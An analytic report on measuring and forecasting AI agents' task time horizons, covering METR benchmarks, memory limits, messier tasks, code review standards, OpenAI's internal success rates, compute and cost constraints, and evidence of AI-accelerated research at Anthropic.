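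He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year. METR would not count it as a three-year task, since most of it could be divided into small pieces and checked one by one. The port used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 72 billion cached ones. If three working years are about 5,800 hours, the agents read about a million uncached tokens for each hour of human work, 17 times the rate assumed for the shop repair. Repeated reviews and attempts probably explain much of the difference. The number of tokens depends so much on how the work is organised that human task time is a poor predictor of how large a window a job requires.

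### Whether memory is still the main obstacle

Many people believe that agents will remain limited until they can learn on the job. A new employee gets much faster over the first year by learning how the systems behave and which shortcuts cause trouble. A model's parameters don't change while it works, so even in its hundredth session, its only information about the company is what its context contains. Much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down or never seemed worth recording. A larger window doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues point out that a system with a very long context has no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing.

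Current benchmarks may hide the problem. Salle and colleagues argue that they are "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk. In real work, people change their minds and give instructions that exist only in the conversation. In *MerchantBench*, a longer simulation, eight models each ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, and the best combination of model and scaffold ended with 27.3% of the net assets that human participants reached. That result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since an agent with perfect memory could still set bad prices.

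The opposite view is that notes and summaries are enough, and agents only have to get better at using them. People also forget most of what they read, and companies rely on documents. An agent can search thousands of pages of notes in seconds and share them with any number of copies of itself. It can also learn this way without changing its parameters. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and improves its own instructions while it plays a game. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games well enough to need fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

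Failed runs also suggest that a lack of memory is often not the cause. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied mostly ignored evidence of the error that was already in the record. In Vending-Bench, agents typically assumed that a delivery had arrived on the morning of the expected day, found the stock missing and never recovered. More memory would not have prevented this mistake, because they had misread a recent email. Backlund and Petersson also argue that memory limits did not cause the failures, because the failures did not coincide with the context filling up. This argument is weaker, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its context filled up, when it had already lost much of its early history.

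For tasks like METR's, with a fixed goal and results that stay on disk, the experiments favour notes and summaries. The case for learning during deployment rests on jobs that last months and depend on lessons from earlier work. Almost nobody has tested such jobs with the model held fixed. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) say that agents such as Codex and Claude Code can already work across several days and sessions if someone organises the work well, but they list memory and adaptation among the open problems. A useful experiment would give an agent a hundred related jobs at one company, once with its notes from the earlier jobs and once without, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If the agent with notes improved as fast as the employee, it would not need to learn in any other way.

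## Do benchmark time horizons carry over to real engineering work?

GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. OpenAI's success rates for October 2026 imply a time horizon of about 2.2 hours on the research tasks that its staff give their agents. An employer who relies on METR's chart needs to know what causes this 18-fold gap and whether it is growing.

### How benchmark tasks differ from work

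When METR introduced the method, it described five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin bases part of his criticism on that list. A program scores every METR task, so the answer needs a fixed format and seldom calls for a value judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to save a limited resource, and can usually recover from a mistake. Almost nothing in the task changes unless the agent changes it.

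The bug in the online shop would be easier to fix in a benchmark than in the real shop. The benchmark instructions would include the rule that each order gets at most one discount, and a hidden test would check the prices of a few sample orders. A real owner might write only that some totals look wrong. The agent would then have to find out whether customers may use a coupon on top of a sale price, which perhaps only a colleague in marketing knows. If it guessed wrong and changed the live prices, customers would pay the wrong amount before anyone noticed. Lee adds that goals often change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

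These complications slow people down too. An hour spent waiting for the marketing colleague makes the task longer for a person, so the wait alone doesn't make METR's scale wrong. The scale overstates what agents can do at work only if the complications hurt agents more than they slow people. At work, someone can also correct the agent halfway through, an advantage it lacks in METR's tests.

METR times people who are new to the project. In one comparison on a few problems in METR's own code, such contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that range holds elsewhere, a 12-hour time horizon represents 40 minutes to two hours and 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

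### Messier tasks

METR tested whether such complications hurt agents more than people. In 2025 it gave most of its tasks a messiness score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature that makes real work awkward, such as a changing environment or a mistake that the agent can't undo. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

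Agents did worse on messier tasks than the time humans took would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on a task of average messiness, its chance on an equally long task three points messier would be about 26%. Making the task six times as long would lower the success rate by the same amount on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.41, the value for Claude Opus 4.5.

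METR also divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier half. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks but rose at a similar pace in both halves. However, the models in this comparison date from March 2025 or earlier. No task scored above eight for messiness, so the comparison can't show how fast agents improve on the messiest work. The tasks also differed in other ways, so messiness may not account for all of the lower success rates.

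### When people review the code

Automated tests can check whether code produces the right output, but a project's maintainers also care whether other people can read and extend it. METR compared the two standards in 2025 on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that none of its solutions could be merged into the project without changes. The solutions lacked tests of their own, had poor documentation or did not follow the project's style.

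Passing solutions already contained most of the useful work, since the reviewers estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring one up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task would take. The finding that none were mergeable rests on only about seven passing solutions (38% of 18), and zero out of seven is compatible with a true mergeable rate of up to about one in three among passing solutions.

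A larger comparison followed in March 2026, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also approved only 68% of 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and METR adjusted the agents' rejection rate for this strictness.

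Stricter review can shorten a time horizon by a much larger percentage than the share of solutions it rejects. Suppose maintainers accept 60% of passing solutions, whatever the length of the task. To get half of its work merged, an agent then has to pass the tests 83% of the time. With a slope of 0.41, it reaches that rate only on tasks about 15 times shorter, so a 12-hour time horizon becomes 47 minutes. If maintainers accept exactly half, the agent would have to pass every time, and no task is short enough for that. If the acceptance rate stays at 60% and the slope doesn't change, the doubling time stays the same.

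In the March comparison, the merge rate improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test results, but METR considers that estimate only suggestive. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments on rejected code and revise it. METR thinks agents might do better with feedback too. The comparison is therefore a fair test of unattended work, but it understates what an agent can do when a reviewer sends its code back for revision.

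### Whether agents save developers time

METR tested AI tools on real work in a 2025 randomized trial. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. With AI allowed, they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Developers' impressions are therefore weak evidence that a tool saves time.

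The result is dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It also contradicts the time horizons less than it seems to. The tasks took about two hours each for people who knew the code well. METR found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so the same tasks would have taken a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour.

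METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw figures suggest.

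The raw figures are too low because some developers refused to join the trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. For example, if a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the other five, AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will find a saving of only 8%.

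Many developers now also run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours may finish three tasks that each took two hours. A trial that records the time spent on each task would count six hours of work, although only two have passed, and so miss most of the gain.

METR has called this form of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives. In one of them, a researcher analysed 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to find an upper limit on the time saved. Such records can't show what staff would have done without the agent. They may have asked it for charts or small tools that they would never have made by hand, in which case the time counted as saved is time they would not have spent.

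### OpenAI's internal success rates

OpenAI has published the most detailed record so far of how agents perform on an employer's own tasks. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones unaided, at least double the March rates. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. The table lists three specific jobs from OpenAI's report and three broader categories, covering August to October, from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

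| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Programming is in the lower half of the table, although METR's benchmark mostly covers programming. But the jobs differ in length and difficulty, so the table doesn't show that agents are worse at programming than at writing reports of the same difficulty.

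The task times are estimates, as nobody timed people doing the work. OpenAI explained in September that an AI agent classified records of its staff's sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report changed the method and extended the series.

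If 40 of 100 sessions have no clear outcome and are left out, a success rate of 46% describes only the other 60. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also easier for agents, which can use a program or a visible result to detect mistakes. The success rate on everything the staff delegate may therefore be lower.

The tasks also change from month to month because researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from these choices. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. But OpenAI also found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which could lower the rate. The published rates don't show which effect was larger.

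An agent can also be useful on tasks it can't finish alone. In the six months covered by the September analysis, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An unaided success rate leaves out tasks that needed even a single one-minute correction.

Delegating a task to an agent can save time even at success rates well below 50%. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes one hour. At March's success rate of 13%, the agent saves 47 minutes of work on average, which is less than the hour spent instructing and checking it. At October's rate of 35%, it saves two hours and six minutes, so the researcher gains a little over an hour. The gain disappears if checking is slow, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to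 correct.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day to run them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a small survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. However, the researchers don't pay for the computing themselves, and their employer makes the agents.

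### Does OpenAI's data contradict METR's trend?

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data show METR's chart is badly misleading about both the current level of AI capabilities and their growth. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's results give 80% time horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

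Naam is right that the levels differ greatly, but the factor of 33 compares the 16 minutes in OpenAI's data with a projection of 8.8 hours. The longest 80% time horizon METR had measured with TH1.1 was about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The projection goes beyond that by using a rule of thumb that five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% time horizon. The gap between OpenAI's figure and METR's measurement is a factor of about 12, though METR measured an older model from another company.

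At 50% success, the gap is 18-fold, between a working week and 2.2 hours. The difference in speed between newcomers and maintainers could explain most of it if OpenAI's estimated hours are for people who know the code. Naam notes that experts may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, and that METR and several forecasters had expected a gap for this reason. Messier tasks and stricter standards would widen it further. The gap is therefore not evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

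Naam's claim about growth is harder to support. The two success rates OpenAI highlights for each month are enough to determine a logistic curve, but small errors in those rates change the curve's slope. The table compares the earlier calculation, which used separate slopes for March and October, with one that uses a single slope for both months. The single-slope approach predicted METR's data better in Nguyen and Fithian's tests.

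| Curves | 50% time horizon, March → October | 80% time horizon, March → October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 minutes → 2.2 hours | 13 → 16 minutes |
| One slope | 37 minutes → 2.5 hours | 7 → 28 minutes |

If the curves are fitted with separate slopes, the 50% time horizon doubles every five months and the 80% time horizon every 19 months, which fits Naam's description of slow growth. If they share one slope, both horizons double about every three and a half months, nearly the same as the 3.6 months reported for METR's November update. The curves with one slope still come within 1.5 percentage points of OpenAI's four success rates, a small error given that an AI classifier estimated those rates.

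These four rates therefore can't show whether growth at OpenAI is slower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's September analysis covered several ranges of task length, and success rates over time on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would test Naam's claim directly. If those rates hardly rose while the rates on longer tasks doubled, he would be right about 80% reliability.

The published growth rates narrow the possibilities for time horizons at a 50% success rate. If horizons doubled every five months on OpenAI's tasks and every 3.6 months on METR's, the ratio between them would nearly double in a year. If both grew at the same rate, OpenAI's tasks would stay about 15 months behind, which is roughly the present delay, since the best models had horizons of two to three and a half hours on METR's tasks between April and August 2025. In both cases agents are improving quickly on real research tasks, and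 the results most weaken forecasts that treated benchmark hours as working hours.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America, which adds that people disagree about what this means. Naam wants Anthropic and other companies to publish similar data. A monthly series from a second company, with task lengths that people had measured, would help more than another reanalysis of these four numbers.

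### Tasks that depend on judgement

Even OpenAI's data leave out much of the work that has no clear outcome. One example is designing new evaluations of AI systems, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model could pass without the ability being tested. In METR's November 2026 update, its staff found none of the models' designs useful.

The models had still improved. According to Newsroom America, METR rated designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A benchmark that only records whether a design was useful would show 0% in both years despite this improvement. A grading scale can instead overstate progress, since a model's scores can rise for years without it producing anything a researcher would use.

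Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that tests judgement without any programming. This makes it less likely that the models' evaluation designs were poor only because the models were unfamiliar with METR's work.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR conclude from these results, in the title of their update, that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Co-author Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He also thinks much more work is needed.

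Progress may well be slower on tasks where a program can't check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best where one can. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows a speed-up in three measures, but they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's grades for evaluation designs cover only a year, which is too short to estimate a growth rate or compare it with the one for software tasks.

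Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that people's advantage in judgement may be shrinking. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described ideas that had come out of conversations with Codex, and one said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are recollections from one company, and it may be hard to say afterwards who had an idea first. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long, while others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced work that needed close checking before it could be used on a larger scale.

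## What could slow the growth of time horizons?

If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they will rise from the working week that GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached in September 2026 to 20 working years by September 2029. Growth at that pace needs ever more computing power, training tasks and money, and any of these could run short. Long contexts are also expensive, and agents remember poorly across them. Both problems could hold agents back, though notes and summaries have been enough so far on tasks like METR's.

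### Training compute

Developers have trained each generation of models with several times more compute than the last, and time horizons have grown alongside compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how time horizons would change if compute grew more slowly.

They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute. This is training compute C multiplied by A, which measures how much further better algorithms make each unit of compute go. Developers improve A by running experiments, which need compute E of their own:

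Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and b sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that of E. If training and experiments get a constant share of all research compute, time horizons grow at the rate

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g(compute)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. These are growth rates of logarithms, so compute that grows 2x a year has half the growth rate of compute that grows 4x.

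Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b. With these values, time horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows 4x a year, time horizons double every 6.8 months, close to the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper. If compute grows only 2x a year, they double every 13.6 months.

The forecast works only if γ stays the same as models get larger. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which the larger and smaller models share the same algorithms. A single slope between the logarithms of compute and time horizon fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91. Correcting for how each model's compute was divided between model size and training text raised the R² to 0.95. The researchers don't consider this decisive because they had only two families, they estimated most of the time horizons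 from benchmark scores, and the trend flattens slightly at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. Delays are longer for longer time horizons and higher success rates because agents are further from reaching them when the slowdown starts. If γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening suggests, even a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

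Agents are already ahead of these dates. If Astra's time horizon really is about 40 hours, a working month is two doublings away. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, agents would reach a working month in November 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay when agents can do tasks that take a person years.

Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that returns to compute are already poor, because each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a million times more effective compute would also lengthen time horizons about 530-fold, so time horizons can grow fast even when extra compute reduces error slowly.

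The weakest assumption is that compute alone limits research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so fast that progress speeds up without more compute. In a version of the model that also includes human staff, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50% if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year. AI assistance could make research labour grow much faster than that, and the growth of time horizons would then no longer closely follow the growth of compute.

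If compute becomes the limit, its growth at the leading companies should fall well below the past rate some months before time horizon growth slows. If time horizon growth slows while compute keeps growing at its past rate, the slowdown would need another explanation.

### The longest useful training run

A company can also use more training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models and found that training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this length around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029).

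A long run misses the improvements that come after it starts. Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date and starts training T years before it. The effective compute is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

where r is the combined growth rate of algorithms and chips. An earlier start gives more training time but worse algorithms and chips, and the two effects balance at T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and the computation a dollar buys improves 1.35x. Then r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate.

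Faster progress in algorithms shortens the longest useful training run. If algorithms improved 9x a year, the longest useful run would be only 4.8 months. A company whose AI systems speed up its research may therefore choose shorter runs, because it gains more from new algorithms than from extra months of training.

According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Suppose training compute has been growing 4x a year. If runs stopped getting longer, it would grow 2.5x a year. If algorithms kept improving 3.5x a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the doubling time of time horizons would rise from about seven months to about eight and a half. Developers could make up for this modest slowdown by building data centres faster or training one model across several of them. Outsiders could recognise this limit if companies published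 how long each run took and how many chips it used. Run lengths would stop growing, and compute per run would grow more slowly unless the number of chips grew faster.

### Reinforcement learning

Some of the faster growth since 2024 may have been a one-off gain from moving compute into reinforcement learning. Suppose total compute grows 4x a year, while reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 20x a year. Its share reaches 5% after one year, 25% after two, and 100% during the third. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than total compute.

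Doubling every three and a half months for two years lengthens time horizons about 116-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old pace of seven months. If growth then returned to the old pace, time horizons would stay about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no return to the old pace, although an average over the past two or three years could hide a slowdown in the last few months.

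Longer tasks also make reinforcement learning less efficient. If a developer rewards only the final result, an attempt produces one success or failure however long it takes. At roughly 60,000 tokens per hour of human work, each result takes 60,000 tokens on a one-hour task and 2.4 million on a 40-hour task. If time horizons grew tenfold a year and developers always trained models on tasks as long as the models' current time horizon, developers would need ten times as much compute each year to get the same number of results.

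The result at the end of a long task also gives little information about which step to change. The agent may have made hundreds of decisions, and a decisive mistake near the start may only become visible much later, as in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. If the agent almost never succeeds, it learns nothing about what works from most attempts. A result that comes out the same way 99 times in 100 carries only about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit when success and failure are equally likely.

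Longer tasks also slow training because developers have to wait longer for the results. If an agent works eight times as fast as a person, a 160-hour task takes it 20 hours. A developer who waited for every attempt before updating the model could make at most about 330 updates in a nine-month run. With one-hour tasks, the limit would be more than 50,000.

Developers can work around these problems by rewarding an agent for each test its program passes, starting it from a saved point halfway through a task, or updating the model while other attempts are still running. They may not need to train on very long tasks, because an agent that makes half as many uncorrected mistakes per step can complete tasks about twice as long. Most of these methods need a program that can check intermediate results, so they help least where feedback is poor.

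If long tasks were holding back reinforcement learning, success rates would keep rising on hour-long and day-long tasks but stall on month-long ones. The longer tasks in METR's TH2 could reveal this pattern if their human completion times are accurate enough.

### The cost of running agents

METR's time horizons don't account for the cost of running an agent. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord points out that in seven years the best models had grown 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold. He asks whether agents are becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace.

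Ord used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money spent on each task. Every agent's curve eventually flattens because using more tokens stops helping. He divided the cost of an attempt by the human task time to get an hourly cost. The last column below multiplies that hourly cost by the task time to give the cost of an attempt again.

| Worker | Human task time | Cost per human hour | Cost of one attempt |
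|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

Running GPT-5 on a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. Two hours was also close to GPT-5's time horizon, so about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks fail. Each success therefore costs $480 on average, twice the cost of having an engineer do the task.

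Agents are much cheaper on tasks that suit them. At the cheapest point on each curve, the hourly cost ranges from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. But agents with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, both at this point and where the curve flattens. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing.

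He also acknowledges that his analysis covers few models and doesn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's price, and he thinks the estimates could be several times too high. If o3's real price was a third of the estimate, o3 cost about as much per hour as the engineer.

High running costs would slow the use of agents before they slowed growth in the time horizons METR measures. METR has free computing credits and lets agents use tokens until their performance stops improving. A company that pays for its own tokens may have to wait for prices to fall before it can use a newly measured ability.

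Ord's chart ends with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the newer evidence is indirect. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of computing a day, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. That is more than Ord's engineer costs, but the researcher may have had several agents working at once, and the figure uses customer prices, not OpenAI's own costs. Better engineering can also lower the price per attempt. OpenAI's context management cut Astra's token use by 49% on the puzzle games that Astra solved both with and without it.

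Cheaper tokens help little with tasks far beyond an agent's time horizon. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with time horizon h needs an average of 2^(t/h) attempts to complete a task of length t. If each attempt costs a tenth of what a person would be paid for the same task, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to 3.3 times its time horizon. Cutting the price by another factor of ten would raise this limit to 6.6 times the current time horizon, as would doubling the time horizon at the original price. Both limits are overestimates, because someone has to check every attempt and an agent that fails a task once often fails it again.

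The best sign that cost is limiting time horizons would be a growing gap between an agent's time horizon with unlimited tokens and its time horizon on a budget equal to a human's wages for the same task. METR could publish both figures from the same runs.

### Power, chips and deliberate pauses

Chip factories, data centres and power plants take years to build. Edelman and Ho, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, expect growing lead times to slow the growth of compute. Money could also run short. If compute is to grow 4x a year and a dollar buys 1.35x as much compute each year, spending has to roughly triple annually. A company that spent $10 billion in 2026 would have to spend about $770 billion in 2030. Such a limit would cause missed construction dates and slower growth in compute well before it affected time horizons.

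Developers could also choose to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A two-month pause would delay later milestones by about two months, or roughly half a doubling, without changing the doubling time afterwards. The delay would be shorter if research on algorithms continued during the pause. Only a lasting agreement to go more slowly would lengthen the doubling time.

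### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any of these limits has begun to slow a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from this study. From all the evidence, METR estimated that the speed-up was about twofold, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3-fold or threefold.

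METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

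METR also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the growth rate of effective compute. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If the two contributed equally and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments also keeps its old pace, labour has to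 rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or ninefold. Cotra puts the required speed-up in labour at four- to ninefold at the start and perhaps tenfold now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Whitfill and colleagues' version that includes staff leads to a similar result. With compute growing 4x a year, research labour would have to grow about 16x a year instead of 1.6x to make time horizons grow 1.7 times as fast. To sustain that speed-up, AI assistance would have to become ten times more valuable every year, so the speed-up could fade even if AI kept helping as much as it does today.

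Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, close to Cotra's figure. According to Infobae, METR gives these answers very little weight because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

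Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and the figure is 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests. Ord also gets 1.4 after allowing for the one-off jump that usually follows a much larger training run, like the one behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part it could publish.

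Readers can't check that reply because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic also had a reason to want its progress to look fast, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which data to provide and turned down a few requests.

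The study also covers only one company, and mainly tasks that are easy to check. Even so, even the lowest estimate shows no slowdown in progress. The evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026 is therefore stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled.

Compute could still become a limit later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds this plausible after further acceleration, though he argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that research can't go faster without more compute for experiments. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case faster research would soon have to wait for more chips. Anthropic's data would then show researchers using ever more AI assistance while the company's models improved no faster than before.

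## How are forecasts of time horizons made?

The simplest way to forecast time horizons is to assume that they will keep doubling as often as they have so far. If the best agent's time horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Solving for t gives the wait until agents reach a chosen time horizon H:

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

### How long until a working month?

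Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, if a working year has 2,000. Since log₂(167/12) is 3.8, agents need 3.8 doublings to get from one to the other. The date depends on which of METR's doubling times the forecaster uses:

| Doubling time | Based on | Days needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | The original seven-month trend | 786 | April 2028 |
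| 131 days | Models since 2023, TH1.1 | 498 | June 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, TH1.1 | 338 | January 2027 |

A modest error in the starting value changes the forecast by much less than this 15-month spread. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon were 20% shorter, the middle date would be only six weeks later. But the interval Lee reports for Opus 4.6, five to 66 hours, is wide enough to matter about as much as the doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, it gives dates from July 2026 to November 2027.

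The doubling time matters more for distant targets, because an error in the starting value shifts every date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling. Going from 12 hours to a working year takes 7.4 doublings. Depending on which of the three doubling times is used, the forecast date for a working year falls between November 2027 and April 2030, a range of 29 months. Uncertainty about the starting value still adds only 16 months.

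Forecasters can also restart the forecast from a newer model. GPT-6 Astra had a reported time horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, which leaves 2.1 doublings to reach the target. At 131 days per doubling, that would happen around June 2027, the same month as in the earlier forecast. The 40-hour figure also makes the top of Opus 4.6's interval look unlikely, although METR measured the two models on different tasks.

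### Which curve to extend

The formula assumes exponential growth, which fitted METR's early data best. In its FAQ, METR rejects the alternative of an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it sees no sign of slowing in the data. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

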